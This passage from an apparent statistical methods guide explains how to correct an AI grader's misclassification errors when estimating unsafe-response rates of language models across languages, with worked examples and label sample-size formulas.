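The interval is θ′ + d ± z·SE′, where SE′ is the standard error from the variance formula with the adjusted inputs and sample sizes. Any part below 0 or above 1 is cut off.

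In Language B, Sp′ is 91/102, Se′ is 81/102 and p′ is 17.1%, so θ′ is 9.2%. The shift is −0.5 points and the margin is 8.7 points, so the interval runs from 0% to 17.4%. The interval for Language A runs from 5.0% to 13.3%. For the unlucky sample with no false flags in A, the interval runs from 8.3% to 14.3%, and its lower end is well below that of the unadjusted interval.

Lee and colleagues publish a short Python function for this calculation. They count correct responses as positive, but the formula works equally well with unsafe responses as positive. A safety tester can use the function unchanged by entering the flagged rate as p, specificity as q0, sensitivity as q1, and the numbers of safe and unsafe validation responses as m0 and m1.

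### Does the interval contain the true rate?

An interval's coverage is the share of repeated studies in which it contains the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. Lee and colleagues measured coverage by simulating a grader with Se = 0.70 and Sp = 0.90, counting incorrect answers as positive. For each of 21 true rates from 0% to 100%, they generated 10,000 data sets, each with 1,000 test responses and 200 validation responses. Half of the validation responses were correct.

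The ordinary interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of the 21 values, presumably those near this grader's threshold of 25% incorrect, where its errors cancel out. At a true rate of 10%, the grader would flag about 16% of responses, with a margin of only 2.3 points. The adjusted interval around the corrected rate contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every value, but it is wider. By the variance formula, its margin at a true rate of 10% would be nearly ten points. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern for three other combinations of Se and Sp, and with 500 validation responses instead of 200.

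The simulated grader has the same error rates in both sets of responses, so these results test the statistical method but not the assumption that the rates are equal. A second test used human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini choose between the same pairs and estimated how often each of six older models won. They used a random tenth of the human votes for validation and the rest as the test set, and repeated the split 100 times.

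| Model | Coverage of corrected 95% interval | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B | 96% | 19.3 points |
| Claude-v1 | 95% | 26.2 points |
| FastChat-T5-3B | 97% | 25.6 points |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 21.0 points |
| LLaMA-13B | 99% | 26.7 points |
| Vicuna-13B | 99% | 17.8 points |

The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. Lee and colleagues give no coverage figures for the raw rates in this test, so the only evidence that raw intervals almost always miss the true rate comes from the simulation. The random split also makes the validation and test pairs alike, which is not guaranteed when a tester labels one model's Hausa responses and uses those labels to correct another model's rate. Intervals about 18 to 27 points wide would be too wide to detect most differences between languages.

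A broader simulation supports the adjusted interval. In *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) generated about a million data sets, with Se and Sp from 0.6 to 1 and 50 to 5,000 validation samples for each. The Lang-Reiczigel interval had coverage close to 95%, if anything slightly above. Four older methods had coverage well below 95%, including three that treat Se and Sp as known.

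The fourth was Rogan and Gladen's interval, which should allow for uncertainty in Se and Sp. Flor and colleagues found it much shorter than the Lang-Reiczigel interval, but the two have similar widths in the running example. The version they tested may have left out the validation terms, so the three-term formula may not share its poor coverage.

### Negative rates

The formula can give an impossible answer. If the grader flags only 60 of 1,000 responses in Language B, and the validation sample still puts its specificity at 0.90, the corrected rate is

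θ̂ = (0.06 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = −5.7%

A specificity of 0.90 implies that the grader would flag 10% of responses even if all of them were safe, yet it flagged 6%. (If the flagged rate is higher than Se, the corrected rate exceeds 100% for the same reason.)

One possible cause is chance. If the grader's true specificity were 0.94, about 8% of validation samples with 100 safe responses would contain ten or more false flags. Negative estimates become common when the true rate is low. If Language B's true rate were 2% instead of 10%, nearly a third of tests like this one would give a negative corrected rate. The other possible cause is that the grader's specificity is lower on the validation responses than on the test responses, for example because the validation sample has more borderline cases. The correction is then wrong, and labeling more responses of the same kind will not fix it.

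Most analysts truncate a negative estimate to zero. No true rate can be negative, so this always brings the individual estimate closer to the truth, but it biases the average upward. With a true rate of 2% in Language B, many estimates would average about 2% before truncation and about 3% after. Truncation also hides the conflict between the two samples. A reader who sees "0%" may think the model never responded unsafely, when the calculation gave −5.7% with a margin of about nine points.

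The adjusted interval for this example runs from 0% to 2.1% after truncation. It looks very precise only because truncation removed the part below zero, which was most of the interval. A tester should therefore publish both the truncated and untruncated estimates, and use the untruncated one in any further calculation, such as an average over several models.

When the corrected rate is negative, Ausvet's calculator shows "<0" instead of a number and describes the result as inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. Flor and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to correct the rate until the conflict is explained. They cite an Australian survey of *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, that reported only uncorrected infection rates. Correcting them for the blood test's errors would have produced negative rates in two age groups.

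In their simulation, about 4% of corrected rates were outside the possible range, although that share depends on the settings they chose. They prefer a Bayesian version of the correction, which represents θ, Se and Sp by probability distributions between 0 and 1. The validation counts determine the distributions for Se and Sp, θ starts out equally likely to take any value, and the test result then updates all three. The estimate can't be negative, and its intervals had about the right coverage and were slightly shorter than the Lang-Reiczigel ones. But because the Bayesian estimate always looks plausible, it can hide a mismatch between the validation and test responses, so the simple formula is worth calculating as a check.

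### Weak graders

Because the variance formula divides by J², the margin of error grows quickly as the grader gets worse. In the table below, the true rate is always 10%, with 1,000 test responses and 100 validation responses of each kind.

| Se | Sp | Youden's J | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.88 | ±3.6 points |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | ±8.3 points |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | ±21.6 points |
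| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | ±46.1 points |

Between the second row and the last, the sum in the brackets grows by a factor of 2.5, but 1/J² grows by a factor of 12. When Mistral Large graded answers to law questions, J was only 0.14 for one of the two models, so dividing by J² multiplies the variance by about 51. With such a grader, the correction is still right on average, apart from a small bias in small samples, but any single corrected rate is too noisy to be of much use.

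The small-sample bias is rarely a concern. In Language B it is about −0.1 points, compared with seven points for the raw rate. Lee and colleagues consider the case where Se and Sp share a value q and the validation sample has equal numbers of each kind of response. They show that the corrected rate then has less bias than the raw rate once the sample exceeds roughly 2q/(2q − 1)² labels, which is about 3 for q = 0.9 and 30 for q = 0.6. Even with less bias, the corrected rate can be less accurate than the raw rate, because the correction adds random error.

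### When the raw rate is closer to the truth

In *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator*, Greiner (2003) treats whether to apply the correction as a separate decision. One way to decide is to compare the mean squared errors of the corrected and uncorrected estimates. Mean squared error is squared bias plus variance, and its square root gives a typical error in percentage points.

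| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of the raw rate | 0.8 points | 7.0 points |
| Typical error of the raw rate | 1.3 points | 7.1 points |
| Typical error of the corrected rate | 1.8 points | 4.3 points |

Correction clearly helps in Language B. In Language A it makes the estimate worse on average, because the raw rate was only 0.8 points too high and the validation sample adds more uncertainty than that. Language A would need about 600 validation responses of each kind before the corrected rate had a smaller typical error than the raw rate.

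Correction reduces the mean squared error if the squared bias of the raw rate is larger than the variance that correction adds. With these samples, the bias has to be more than about 1.6 points in Language A and 4.1 points in Language B. A tester can only estimate the bias from the same validation sample, so the comparison is a rough guide when the squared bias and the added variance are close.

Interval coverage matters as well as mean squared error. The ordinary 95% interval around Language A's raw rate would contain the true rate about 87% of the time, which is too low but not disastrous. The ordinary interval around Language B's raw rate would almost never contain the true rate. A tester who corrected only B's rate might get the most accurate pair of numbers, but would be choosing the method for each language after seeing the results. Publishing raw and corrected rates for every language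 avoids that problem.

### Bootstrap intervals and repeated prompts

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. Edwards and colleagues recommend a version that resamples both the main study and the validation data. In Language B, it would go as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 verdicts at random from the 1,000 test verdicts, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Calculate p.
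2. Draw 100 of the safe validation responses and 100 of the unsafe ones in the same way. Calculate Sp and Se. If the original validation sample was a random draw instead of a fixed number of each kind, resample all of it together.
3. Calculate θ̂ from the three new values.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95% interval.

Resampling only the test verdicts would again wrongly treat Se and Sp as known. The bootstrap also shares the delta method's weakness with small counts. If the validation sample contains no false flags, no resample will either, and every repetition will estimate specificity as 1. Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2023), in an abstract on the Stanford Health Care website, warn that large-sample formulas and the conventional bootstrap may both be invalid when a disease is rare and the test's error rates are uncertain.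 The same warning applies to a safety test with few unsafe responses, so the adjusted interval is the better default there.

The bootstrap's main advantage is that it can handle responses that are not independent. The variance formula assumes independence, but many tests collect several responses to each prompt. In each language, IndicSafe has ten responses per prompt, and the human-labeled sample in *TukaBench* has five. If a prompt leads one model to give a borderline response that is hard to grade, it may well do the same with other models.

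Suppose the 1,000 test responses in Language B came from 200 prompts with five responses each, and verdicts on responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the flagged rate would be three times the value used in the formula, and the margin of error would rise from 8.3 to 9.6 points. If the grader's errors in the validation sample were also correlated in this way, the margin would be 14.4 points.

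A cluster bootstrap deals with this by resampling prompts instead of responses. Each time it draws a prompt, it takes all of that prompt's responses with their verdicts and human labels. If a prompt appears in both the test set and the validation sample, the two sets are not independent, so the tester should draw it once for both. The method applies to any grouped data. For example, the 2,960 criticisms that scientists rated for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* come from reviews of only 82 papers, so the paper is the natural unit to resample.

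Even this interval can be too narrow when there are few prompts. Fifty prompts may include only a few that ever produce a false flag, and having ten models respond to each prompt adds little information about how the grader would treat new prompts.

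## Other corrections and how to choose among them

The Rogan-Gladen estimator takes only sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) from the validation sample. If that sample is a random draw from the test, the share of its responses that people labeled unsafe is also a direct estimate of the true unsafe rate θ. Newer estimators use that share too, which can halve the margin of error in Language B. But they depend more on how the tester drew the sample, and with the wrong kind of sample they can widen a false gap between languages.

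### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023 as a general way to combine many cheap predictions with a few reliable labels. For an unsafe rate, the formula is

θ̂ = p − (p_val − θ_val)

Here p is the flagged rate in the test, p_val is the share of the validation sample that the grader flags, and θ_val is the share that people label unsafe. The term in parentheses is the grader's average error in the validation sample. PPI subtracts it from the flagged rate, assuming the average error is the same in the test.

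Suppose a tester in Language B has 1,000 test responses, and the grader flags 17% of them. The tester draws another 200 at random for people to label, and they mark 22 unsafe. The grader catches 18 of those 22 and wrongly flags 20 safe ones. By chance, 11% of this sample is unsafe instead of 10%, and the grader flags 19% of it instead of 17%. PPI estimates the unsafe rate as 17% − (19% − 11%) = 9%.

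The same formula can be written as θ_val + (p − p_val). In this form, PPI starts from the human-labeled rate of 11% and lowers it by two points because the sample has two points more flags than the test. PPI++ multiplies that adjustment by a weight, λ:

θ̂ = θ_val + λ(p − p_val)

With λ = 0 the grader plays no part, and λ = 1 is plain PPI. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the estimate is right on average for any λ fixed in advance, and its variance is smallest when

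λ = [n/(n + m)] × θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)]

The second factor equals the precision minus the unsafe share of unflagged responses. In this sample it is 18/38 − 4/162, or 0.45. Multiplying it by 1,000/1,200 gives λ = 0.37, so PPI++ lowers the human-labeled rate by only 0.7 points, to 10.3%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that the Rogan-Gladen estimator is also a case of the PPI++ formula, with λ = 1/J.

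| Method | λ | Estimate in Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 11.0% |
| PPI++ | 0.37 | 10.3% |
| PPI | 1 | 9.0% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.42 | 8.2% |

The right weight depends on why the two flagged rates differ. If the validation sample has more flags only because it contains more unsafe responses than the test, each extra point of flags corresponds to 1/J extra points of unsafe responses, and Rogan-Gladen's weight of 1/J is correct. If the validation sample is random, many of the extra flags are false positives that occurred by chance, so that weight is too large.

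### The precision-based estimator and maximum likelihood

Another way to use the same labels is to ask how many flagged responses are unsafe, and how many unflagged ones. If v is the precision and u is the unsafe share of unflagged responses, both from the validation sample, then

θ̂ = p·v + (1 − p)·u

This is the reweighted estimate of θ that a tester gets from labeling fixed numbers of flagged and unflagged responses. It assumes that v and u are the same in the test as in the sample. If the sample is random, p can come from all 1,200 responses, of which the grader flagged 208, or 17.3%. The estimate is then 0.173 × 18/38 + 0.827 × 4/162 = 10.3%. PPI++ gives the same result, and the two always agree when calculated this way.

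Joint maximum likelihood finds the values of θ, Se and Sp that make all of the data most probable. A flagged test response has probability p = J·θ + (1 − Sp), and an unflagged one has probability 1 − p. A validation response falls into one of the four cells of the two-by-two table, with probabilities θ·Se, θ(1 − Se), (1 − θ)(1 − Sp) and (1 − θ)Sp. *Efficient Inference* maximizes the product of these probabilities numerically, but with two verdicts and two labels the maximum can be calculated directly. Simple proportions estimate p, v and u, which determine θ, Se and Sp, so the result is the precision-based estimate again.

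Unlike the PPI and Rogan-Gladen estimates, the precision-based estimate can't be negative, because it is a weighted average of two proportions. Its weak point is u, which is estimated from the few unsafe responses that the grader missed.

The method also extends to graders that give scores. A tester can estimate the unsafe share at each score, then average these shares, weighted by how common each score is in the test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* simulated three-level ratings. When the ratings were not linearly related to the human scores, estimating the average human score separately at each rating level gave some of the narrowest intervals, and plain PPI gave the widest.

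### Which estimate is most precise

With a random validation sample and a test set so large that p has almost no error, the variances are

- human labels alone: θ(1 − θ)/m
- PPI: [(1 − θ)(1 − Sp) + θ(1 − Se) − (p − θ)²]/m
- PPI++: θ(1 − θ)·S / [p(1 − p)·m]
- Rogan-Gladen: S / (J²·m)

where S = (1 − θ)·Sp(1 − Sp) + θ·Se(1 − Se). In Language B, S is 0.081 + 0.016 = 0.097, so the Rogan-Gladen variance is 0.097/0.49 = 0.198 divided by m. For PPI, the sum is 0.090 + 0.020 − 0.005 = 0.105. The table gives the variances as multiples of 1/m, followed by the 95% margins of error for 1,000 test responses and 200 labels.

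| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.090 (±4.2 points) | 0.090 (±4.2 points) |
| PPI | 0.028 (±3.0 points) | 0.105 (±5.1 points) |
| PPI++, precision-based, maximum likelihood | 0.025 (±2.6 points) | 0.062 (±3.6 points) |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.034 (±3.4 points) | 0.198 (±7.0 points) |

In Language A, every correction is much better than ignoring the grader, and the choice among them matters little. In Language B, PPI and Rogan-Gladen are both worse than ignoring the grader and reporting the share of the 200 human-labeled responses that were marked unsafe.

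Plain PPI does badly in B because it counts each extra flag in the sample as one extra unsafe response. More than half of B's flags are wrong, and a flagged response is only 45 percentage points more likely to be unsafe than an unflagged one. With a large test set, the best λ is therefore 0.45. The variance rises symmetrically on either side of that value, so it is higher at λ = 1 (plain PPI) than at λ = 0 (human labels alone). In general, plain PPI beats human labels alone only if the best λ is above one half, as in Language A, where it is 0.82.

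*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, PPI always has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the grader is perfect. The same reasoning explains this result, because the best λ can't exceed 1, so PPI's weight of 1 is always closer to it than Rogan-Gladen's weight of 1/J. The paper also proves that PPI++ with the best λ, the precision-based estimator and maximum likelihood all reach the lowest variance possible without further assumptions.

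Lee and colleagues work out when Rogan-Gladen does better than human labels alone, for a grader whose Se and Sp are equal. In the most favorable case, where half of the responses are unsafe, both must be above about 0.85. By their formula, both must be at least 0.93 if 10% are unsafe, and 0.98 if 2% are. Many graders would not be accurate enough in a language where the model is mostly safe.

*Efficient Inference* checked its theory on simulated data sets of 2,000 responses, with Se and Sp from 0.6 to 0.8 and 20, 100 or 200 human labels. All of the corrected 90% intervals contained the true rate about 90% of the time, except that Rogan-Gladen intervals contained it more often when there were few labels. When Se and Sp were equal, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. With Se and Sp at 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.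 The simulations included no grader as good as the one in Language A, where the difference in width is much smaller.

A test on real votes from Chatbot Arena gave the same ranking. It estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. Each estimate used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the grader, along with human votes on a tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons.

| Method | Average width of 90% interval |
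|---|---|
| PPI++, precision-based, maximum likelihood | 27 to 30 points |
| PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 points |

The Rogan-Gladen intervals contained the true rate every time, but only because they covered most of the possible range. Even in the best result, the graders, whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added nothing to the human votes. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide.

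PPI++ at least does little harm when the grader is weak. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate relies more on the human labels, whereas the Rogan-Gladen weight grows without limit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows this on law questions, where Gemma 3 12B answered 33.4% correctly and Mistral Large marked 72.3% of its answers correct. With labels on a third of the questions, PPI++ estimated 37.0% (interval 32.2% to 42.1%) and Rogan-Gladen estimated 1.9% (interval 0% to 37.8%).

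### When the validation sample has a different unsafe rate

All of these comparisons assume a random validation sample. Testers often add unsafe responses to the sample because a random one contains so few. If half of the validation sample in Language B is unsafe, the grader flags 45% of it, compared with 17% of the test. PPI then gives 50% − (45% − 17%) = 22%, more than twice the true rate. The precision-based estimator is further off, giving 30%, because v rises to 0.89 and u to 0.18. Rogan-Gladen still gives 10%, since Se and Sp don't depend on the share of unsafe responses.

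In general, the error from such a sample is

(1 − λJ)(θ_val − θ)

The bias is zero if the sample has the right unsafe rate or if λ = 1/J. Rogan-Gladen uses λ = 1/J, which makes it noisy in a random sample, but no other weight removes the bias when the sample's unsafe rate is wrong.

The size of the error also differs between languages. With the same kind of sample in Language A, PPI gives 14.8% and the precision-based estimator gives 18.8%. PPI would widen the false gap from 6.2 to 7.2 points, and the precision-based estimator would widen it to 11.4.

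The ranking reverses when the sample has equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, because v and u are still correct but the apparent Se and Sp are not. The table shows the average estimate in Language B if the tester does not adjust for how the sample was drawn.

| Validation sample | Human labels alone | PPI | Precision-based | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
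| Half unsafe by human label | 50% | 22% | 30% | 10% |
| Half flagged by the grader | 25% | −8% | 10% | −30% |

Reweighting Se and Sp corrects the last figure, and Rogan-Gladen then gives exactly the same estimate as the precision-based estimator. PPI++ needs care with this design because its factor n/(n + m) assumes a random sample. With 1,000 test responses and 200 labels, PPI++ would give about 12%.

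Lee and colleagues simulated a shift in the unsafe rate, using wrong answers instead of unsafe responses. Half of the test answers were wrong, while the share of wrong answers in the validation sample ranged from 25% to 75%. The grader had Se = 0.70 and Sp = 0.90 in both samples. Over 10,000 repetitions, only Rogan-Gladen stayed correct on average whenever the two shares differed. At the two extremes, according to the error formula, PPI is off by 10 percentage points, as much as the uncorrected rate, and the precision-based estimator is off by 16 to 18 points.

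*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirms this by comparing Rogan-Gladen with another method, which converts the grader's numerical scores into expected human labels. That method's estimate was 14 points too low when positives made up 30% of the validation sample and 14 points too high when they made up 70%. The average Rogan-Gladen bias stayed below 0.7 points. Without a shift, the score-based method needed far fewer labels for the same precision. Part of that advantage probably comes from the extra detail in the scores and part from not dividing by J, which was about 0.44.

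Both simulations held the grader's error rates fixed while the unsafe rate changed, as Rogan-Gladen requires.

The choice of correction can greatly change a published rate. In Mondal and colleagues' Bengali sample, people judged 80% of responses unsafe and the grader flagged 88%, but it flagged only 66.4% of the full test. If the grader missed no unsafe responses in the sample, the corrected rate is 58% with PPI, 60% with the precision-based estimator and 44% with Rogan-Gladen. We can't tell which is closest to the true rate without knowing why the grader flagged a much larger share of the sample than of the full test.

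### Borrowing strength across languages

When each language has few labels, a tester may want to use the labels from all languages to estimate each one's Se and Sp. A Bayesian hierarchical model does this by assuming that each language's Se and Sp come from a common distribution. The model pulls each language's estimates toward the average of all languages, strongly if the language has few labels and only slightly if it has many.

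*Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) applies such a model to a disputed coronavirus survey in Santa Clara County, California, in which 50 of 3,330 people (1.5%) tested positive for antibodies. The test had given the right result for 399 of 401 samples known to be negative and 103 of 122 known to be positive. The model allowed for uncertainty in those figures and gave a 95% interval of 0% to 1.8% for the infection rate, so nearly all of the positive results could have been false.

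The survey team later added more validation data, for a total of 13 studies of specificity and 3 of sensitivity. The results varied too much between studies to treat the error rates as constant. Gelman and Carpenter therefore let each study have its own, drawn from a normal distribution on the log-odds scale:

log[Sp_j / (1 − Sp_j)] ~ Normal(μ, σ)

with a separate μ and σ for sensitivity. The spread σ controls the pooling. If σ is zero, every study has the same error rate, and if it is very large, the studies tell us almost nothing about one another.

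Three sensitivity studies were too few to estimate σ, so the result depended on the prior, the range of values the analysts considered plausible beforehand. With a weak prior on the two spreads, the interval for the infection rate ran from 0% to 16%, although only 1.5% of people had tested positive, because under the model the test could have missed nearly every infection. With a stronger prior, which kept the error rates in different studies closer together, the interval was 0.1% to 2.1%.

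In a multilingual test, each language takes the place of a study. A test in 12 languages might provide enough data to estimate σ, but with two or three languages the estimate would depend on the prior. The stronger prior from the coronavirus analysis would be a poor choice because it favors a σ of around 0.3 or less. With σ = 0.3, the specificities in two languages would typically differ by about 0.4 on the log-odds scale, but those in Languages A and B, 0.98 and 0.90, differ by 1.7.

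Too much pooling brings back part of the false gap. If pooling moved the estimated specificity in B from 0.90 to 0.92, the Rogan-Gladen rate there would be 12.5% instead of 10%. Complete pooling, which uses the average Se and Sp in both languages, would widen the false gap from 6.2 to 7.8 points. A tester should try several priors on σ and report how much the gap changes. *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022) provides code for the original analysis that a tester could adapt. If the validation sample is random, the model should also use the human-labeled unsafe share as evidence about θ, as joint maximum likelihood does.

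### Corrections without human labels

Latent-class methods are meant to estimate error rates without reference labels. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to do this by giving each person in two populations the same two imperfect tests. In a multilingual evaluation, the tests would be two graders that both mark each response, and the populations would be responses in two languages.

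Each language yields four patterns of verdicts (both graders flag, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does). Since the four shares add up to one, that makes three independent numbers per language, or six in all. There are also six unknowns: a true unsafe rate for each language, and a sensitivity and specificity for each grader. Maximum likelihood can therefore estimate all of them, but only under three assumptions:

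- The true unsafe rates differ between the languages.
- The graders make their mistakes independently, among truly safe responses and among truly unsafe ones.
- Each grader has the same sensitivity and specificity in both languages.

The last assumption, that error rates are the same across languages, is the one in doubt. Letting them differ by language would raise the number of unknowns from six to ten, but there would still be only six numbers to estimate them from. Veterinary researchers can sometimes defend the assumption. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests for exposure to Brucella spp.*, a study of livestock in Tanzania, argues that its tests worked equally well in both groups because the animals were largely the same breeds and the laboratories used the same protocols. That argument is much harder to make for responses in different languages.

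If the assumptions fail, the model can be wrong without any sign of trouble. Suppose two graders both have the error rates of the running example, and the true unsafe rate is 10% in both languages. In Language A, their mistakes are independent. In Language B, they catch unsafe responses independently, but about 83% of each grader's false flags are on responses the other also wrongly flags, perhaps because the same odd phrasing confuses both. The Hui-Walter model would then fit the data perfectly with Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.98 in both languages, and estimate unsafe rates of 10% in A and 17% in B. The correction would widen the false gap in the raw results and seem to confirm it.

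*Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis* notes that other researchers have called these models "weakly identifiable", meaning that small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the results. It also cites limited simulations in which unequal accuracy pulled the estimated sensitivity toward its value in the population with more disease.

With three graders, a tester could fit each language separately and would not need to assume equal error rates across languages. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains that three tests in a single population give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. The three graders would still have to make their mistakes independently, but language models trained on similar text probably share many weaknesses, especially in languages with little training data. Latent-class estimates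 are at best a rough check, and a small set of human labels is better evidence.

### Choosing a method

The first thing to settle is how the validation sample was drawn.

- **At random from the tested model's own responses:** use PPI++ or the precision-based estimator, which give the same answer. Plain PPI has no advantage over them here.
- **Fixed numbers of flagged and unflagged responses:** use the precision-based estimator, with the flagged rate p from the full test.
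- **Extra unsafe responses, an existing benchmark or another model's responses:** use Rogan-Gladen, provided there is good reason to think that Se and Sp are the same as in the test.

Comparing the flagged rates in the sample and the test checks the first design without any extra labeling. In Language B, with 200 labels and 1,000 test responses, the two rates should usually be within about six percentage points of each other. A larger difference suggests that the sample isn't random.

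The number of models matters because PPI++ and the precision-based estimator need new labels for each model in each language. Those labels are usually worth collecting for one or two models. For a long series of models, Rogan-Gladen can reuse one set of error rates if the rates are stable across models, but checking their stability requires some new labels.

The choice of method matters less when the grader is good, as in Language A. With a weak grader, PPI++ on a random sample is the safest option, and a λ close to zero shows that the grader is adding little. Rogan-Gladen can't fall back on the human labels alone in this way, so if its margin of error is wider than the gap the tester wants to measure, the tester needs a better grader or a random sample of human labels. The tester should choose the method before seeing the corrected rates.

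## How many human labels each language needs

The choice of correction affects how many responses people have to label. To measure a 10% unsafe rate to within three percentage points, a tester might need about 100 labels in Language A and more than 1,000 in Language B. These numbers come from solving the variance formulas for m, the size of the validation sample.

### From a margin of error to a sample size

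The tester first chooses h, the largest acceptable margin of error around the corrected rate. For a 95% margin, the variance of the corrected rate can be at most (h/1.96)², which is 0.000234 for a margin of three percentage points. A gap between two languages is less certain than either rate, so detecting small gaps requires a smaller h.

The rest of the plan has four steps:

1. Run the grader on the whole test, which gives n and the flagged rate p.
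2. Label a random pilot sample in each language and calculate rough values of Se, Sp and θ.
3. Put these values into the formula for the chosen method and solve for m.
4. Label the remaining responses. The pilot labels count toward m if the tester drew them in the same way.

The formula is simplest for human labels alone. Their variance is θ(1 − θ)/m, so the number required is

m_h = θ(1 − θ) / (h/1.96)²

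At θ = 10% and h = 3 points, this is 0.09/0.000234, or 384, however good the grader is.

For PPI++, we also need ρ², the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels:

ρ² = θ(1 − θ)J² / [p(1 − p)]

This is 0.72 in Language A and 0.31 in Language B. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a sample-size formula for a closely related estimator. Solved for the number of human labels, it is

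m = (1 − ρ²) / (1/m_h − ρ²/N)

where N is the number of responses with a grader verdict, labeled or not. As N grows, m falls toward m_h(1 − ρ²), which is 106 in A and 264 in B. No amount of automatic grading can bring it lower.

For Rogan-Gladen, the formula is

m = [(1 − θ)√(Sp(1 − Sp)) + θ√(Se(1 − Se))]² / [J²(h/1.96)² − p(1 − p)/n]

In Language B with n = 5,000, the numerator is (0.27 + 0.04)² = 0.0961 and the denominator is 0.0001148 − 0.0000282 = 0.0000866, so m is 1,110.

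### Splitting the labels between safe and unsafe responses

The Rogan-Gladen formula assumes the best split between safe responses, m0, and unsafe ones, m1. One more safe label reduces the sum in the variance formula by about (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m0², and one more unsafe label reduces it by about θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m1². If one of these is larger, moving labels toward it helps, so the best split makes them equal:

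m0/m1 = [(1 − θ)/θ] · √[Sp(1 − Sp) / (Se(1 − Se))]

In Language B, the ratio of labels on safe responses to labels on unsafe ones should be 9 × √(0.09/0.16), or 6.75, so 967 of the 1,110 labels should go to safe responses and 143 to unsafe ones. In Language A, the ratio is 4.2.

Lee and colleagues recommend a simpler rule, m0/m1 ≈ (1/p − 1)·√[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)], which has the same form whichever class is treated as positive. They derive it for graders whose Se and Sp are both close to 1. For such graders, the flagged rate p is close to the true rate θ and can replace it. In Language B, where p is 17% and θ is 10%, the rule gives about 3.5 instead of 6.75.

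A moderately wrong ratio adds few labels here. The tester in Language B needs about 1,170 labels with a ratio of 3.5, compared with 1,110 at the best ratio. A random sample, which has a ratio of about 9, needs 1,120. An even split needs 1,720 because it uses too many labels to estimate sensitivity.

The tester also can't choose m0 and m1 directly, because nobody knows which responses are unsafe until they are labeled. Finding 143 unsafe responses by random sampling would take about 1,430 labels, so the "best" split would require more labels than the random sample it is supposed to improve on. The split is mainly useful when a pool of labeled responses already exists.

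A tester can, however, choose how many flagged and unflagged responses to label. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, derive a rule that gives more labels to groups where the automatic prediction leaves more uncertainty. With the grader's verdicts as the groups, the same principle gives

flagged labels / unflagged labels = √(TP × FP) / √(FN × TN)

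Language B has 80 true positives, 90 false positives, 20 misses and 810 true negatives per 1,000 responses, so labels should be split between flagged and unflagged responses in a ratio of 85 to 127. Flagged responses make up only 17% of the test but should get 40% of the labels, because nearly half of them are unsafe and it is hard to tell which from the flag alone.

### Labels for a margin of three points

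The table gives the number of human labels needed for a margin of ±3 points, assuming 5,000 test responses and a true unsafe rate of 10%.

| Method | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision-based, sampled by verdict | 81 | 197 |
| PPI++, random sample | 112 | 270 |
| Plain PPI, random sample | 130 | 510 |
| Rogan-Gladen, best split | 150 | 1,110 |
| Rogan-Gladen, half unsafe | 207 | 1,721 |
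| Human labels alone | 384 | 384 |

Every method that uses the grader needs at least twice as many labels in B as in A. If each language gets the same number of labels, as in many studies, the estimated rate is therefore least certain in the language with the worst grader.

With Rogan-Gladen, language B needs 7.4 times as many labels. The grader makes more mistakes in B, which multiplies the numerator of the formula by about four. The correction also divides by a smaller J, which magnifies all remaining uncertainty and multiplies the number of labels needed by another 1.6. The rest of the increase comes from the flagged rate, which is also less certain in B. With PPI++, B needs only 2.4 times as many labels, because PPI++ relies more on the human labels when the grader is worse.

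The figures for sampling by verdict are too low for A. Its 81 labels include 57 unflagged responses, but only about one unflagged response in 90 is unsafe, so more than half of samples that size would contain no misses. Even when a sample of 57 contains none, the miss rate could be as high as about 5% (a rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the sample size). A miss rate that high would add 4.7 points to the unsafe rate, more than the margin the tester planned for.

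A sensible minimum is therefore 3(1 − p)/h unflagged labels, which is 89 in A and 83 in B. The plan for B already has 118. In A, the minimum raises the total to about 113, so sampling by verdict no longer saves any labels compared with PPI++.

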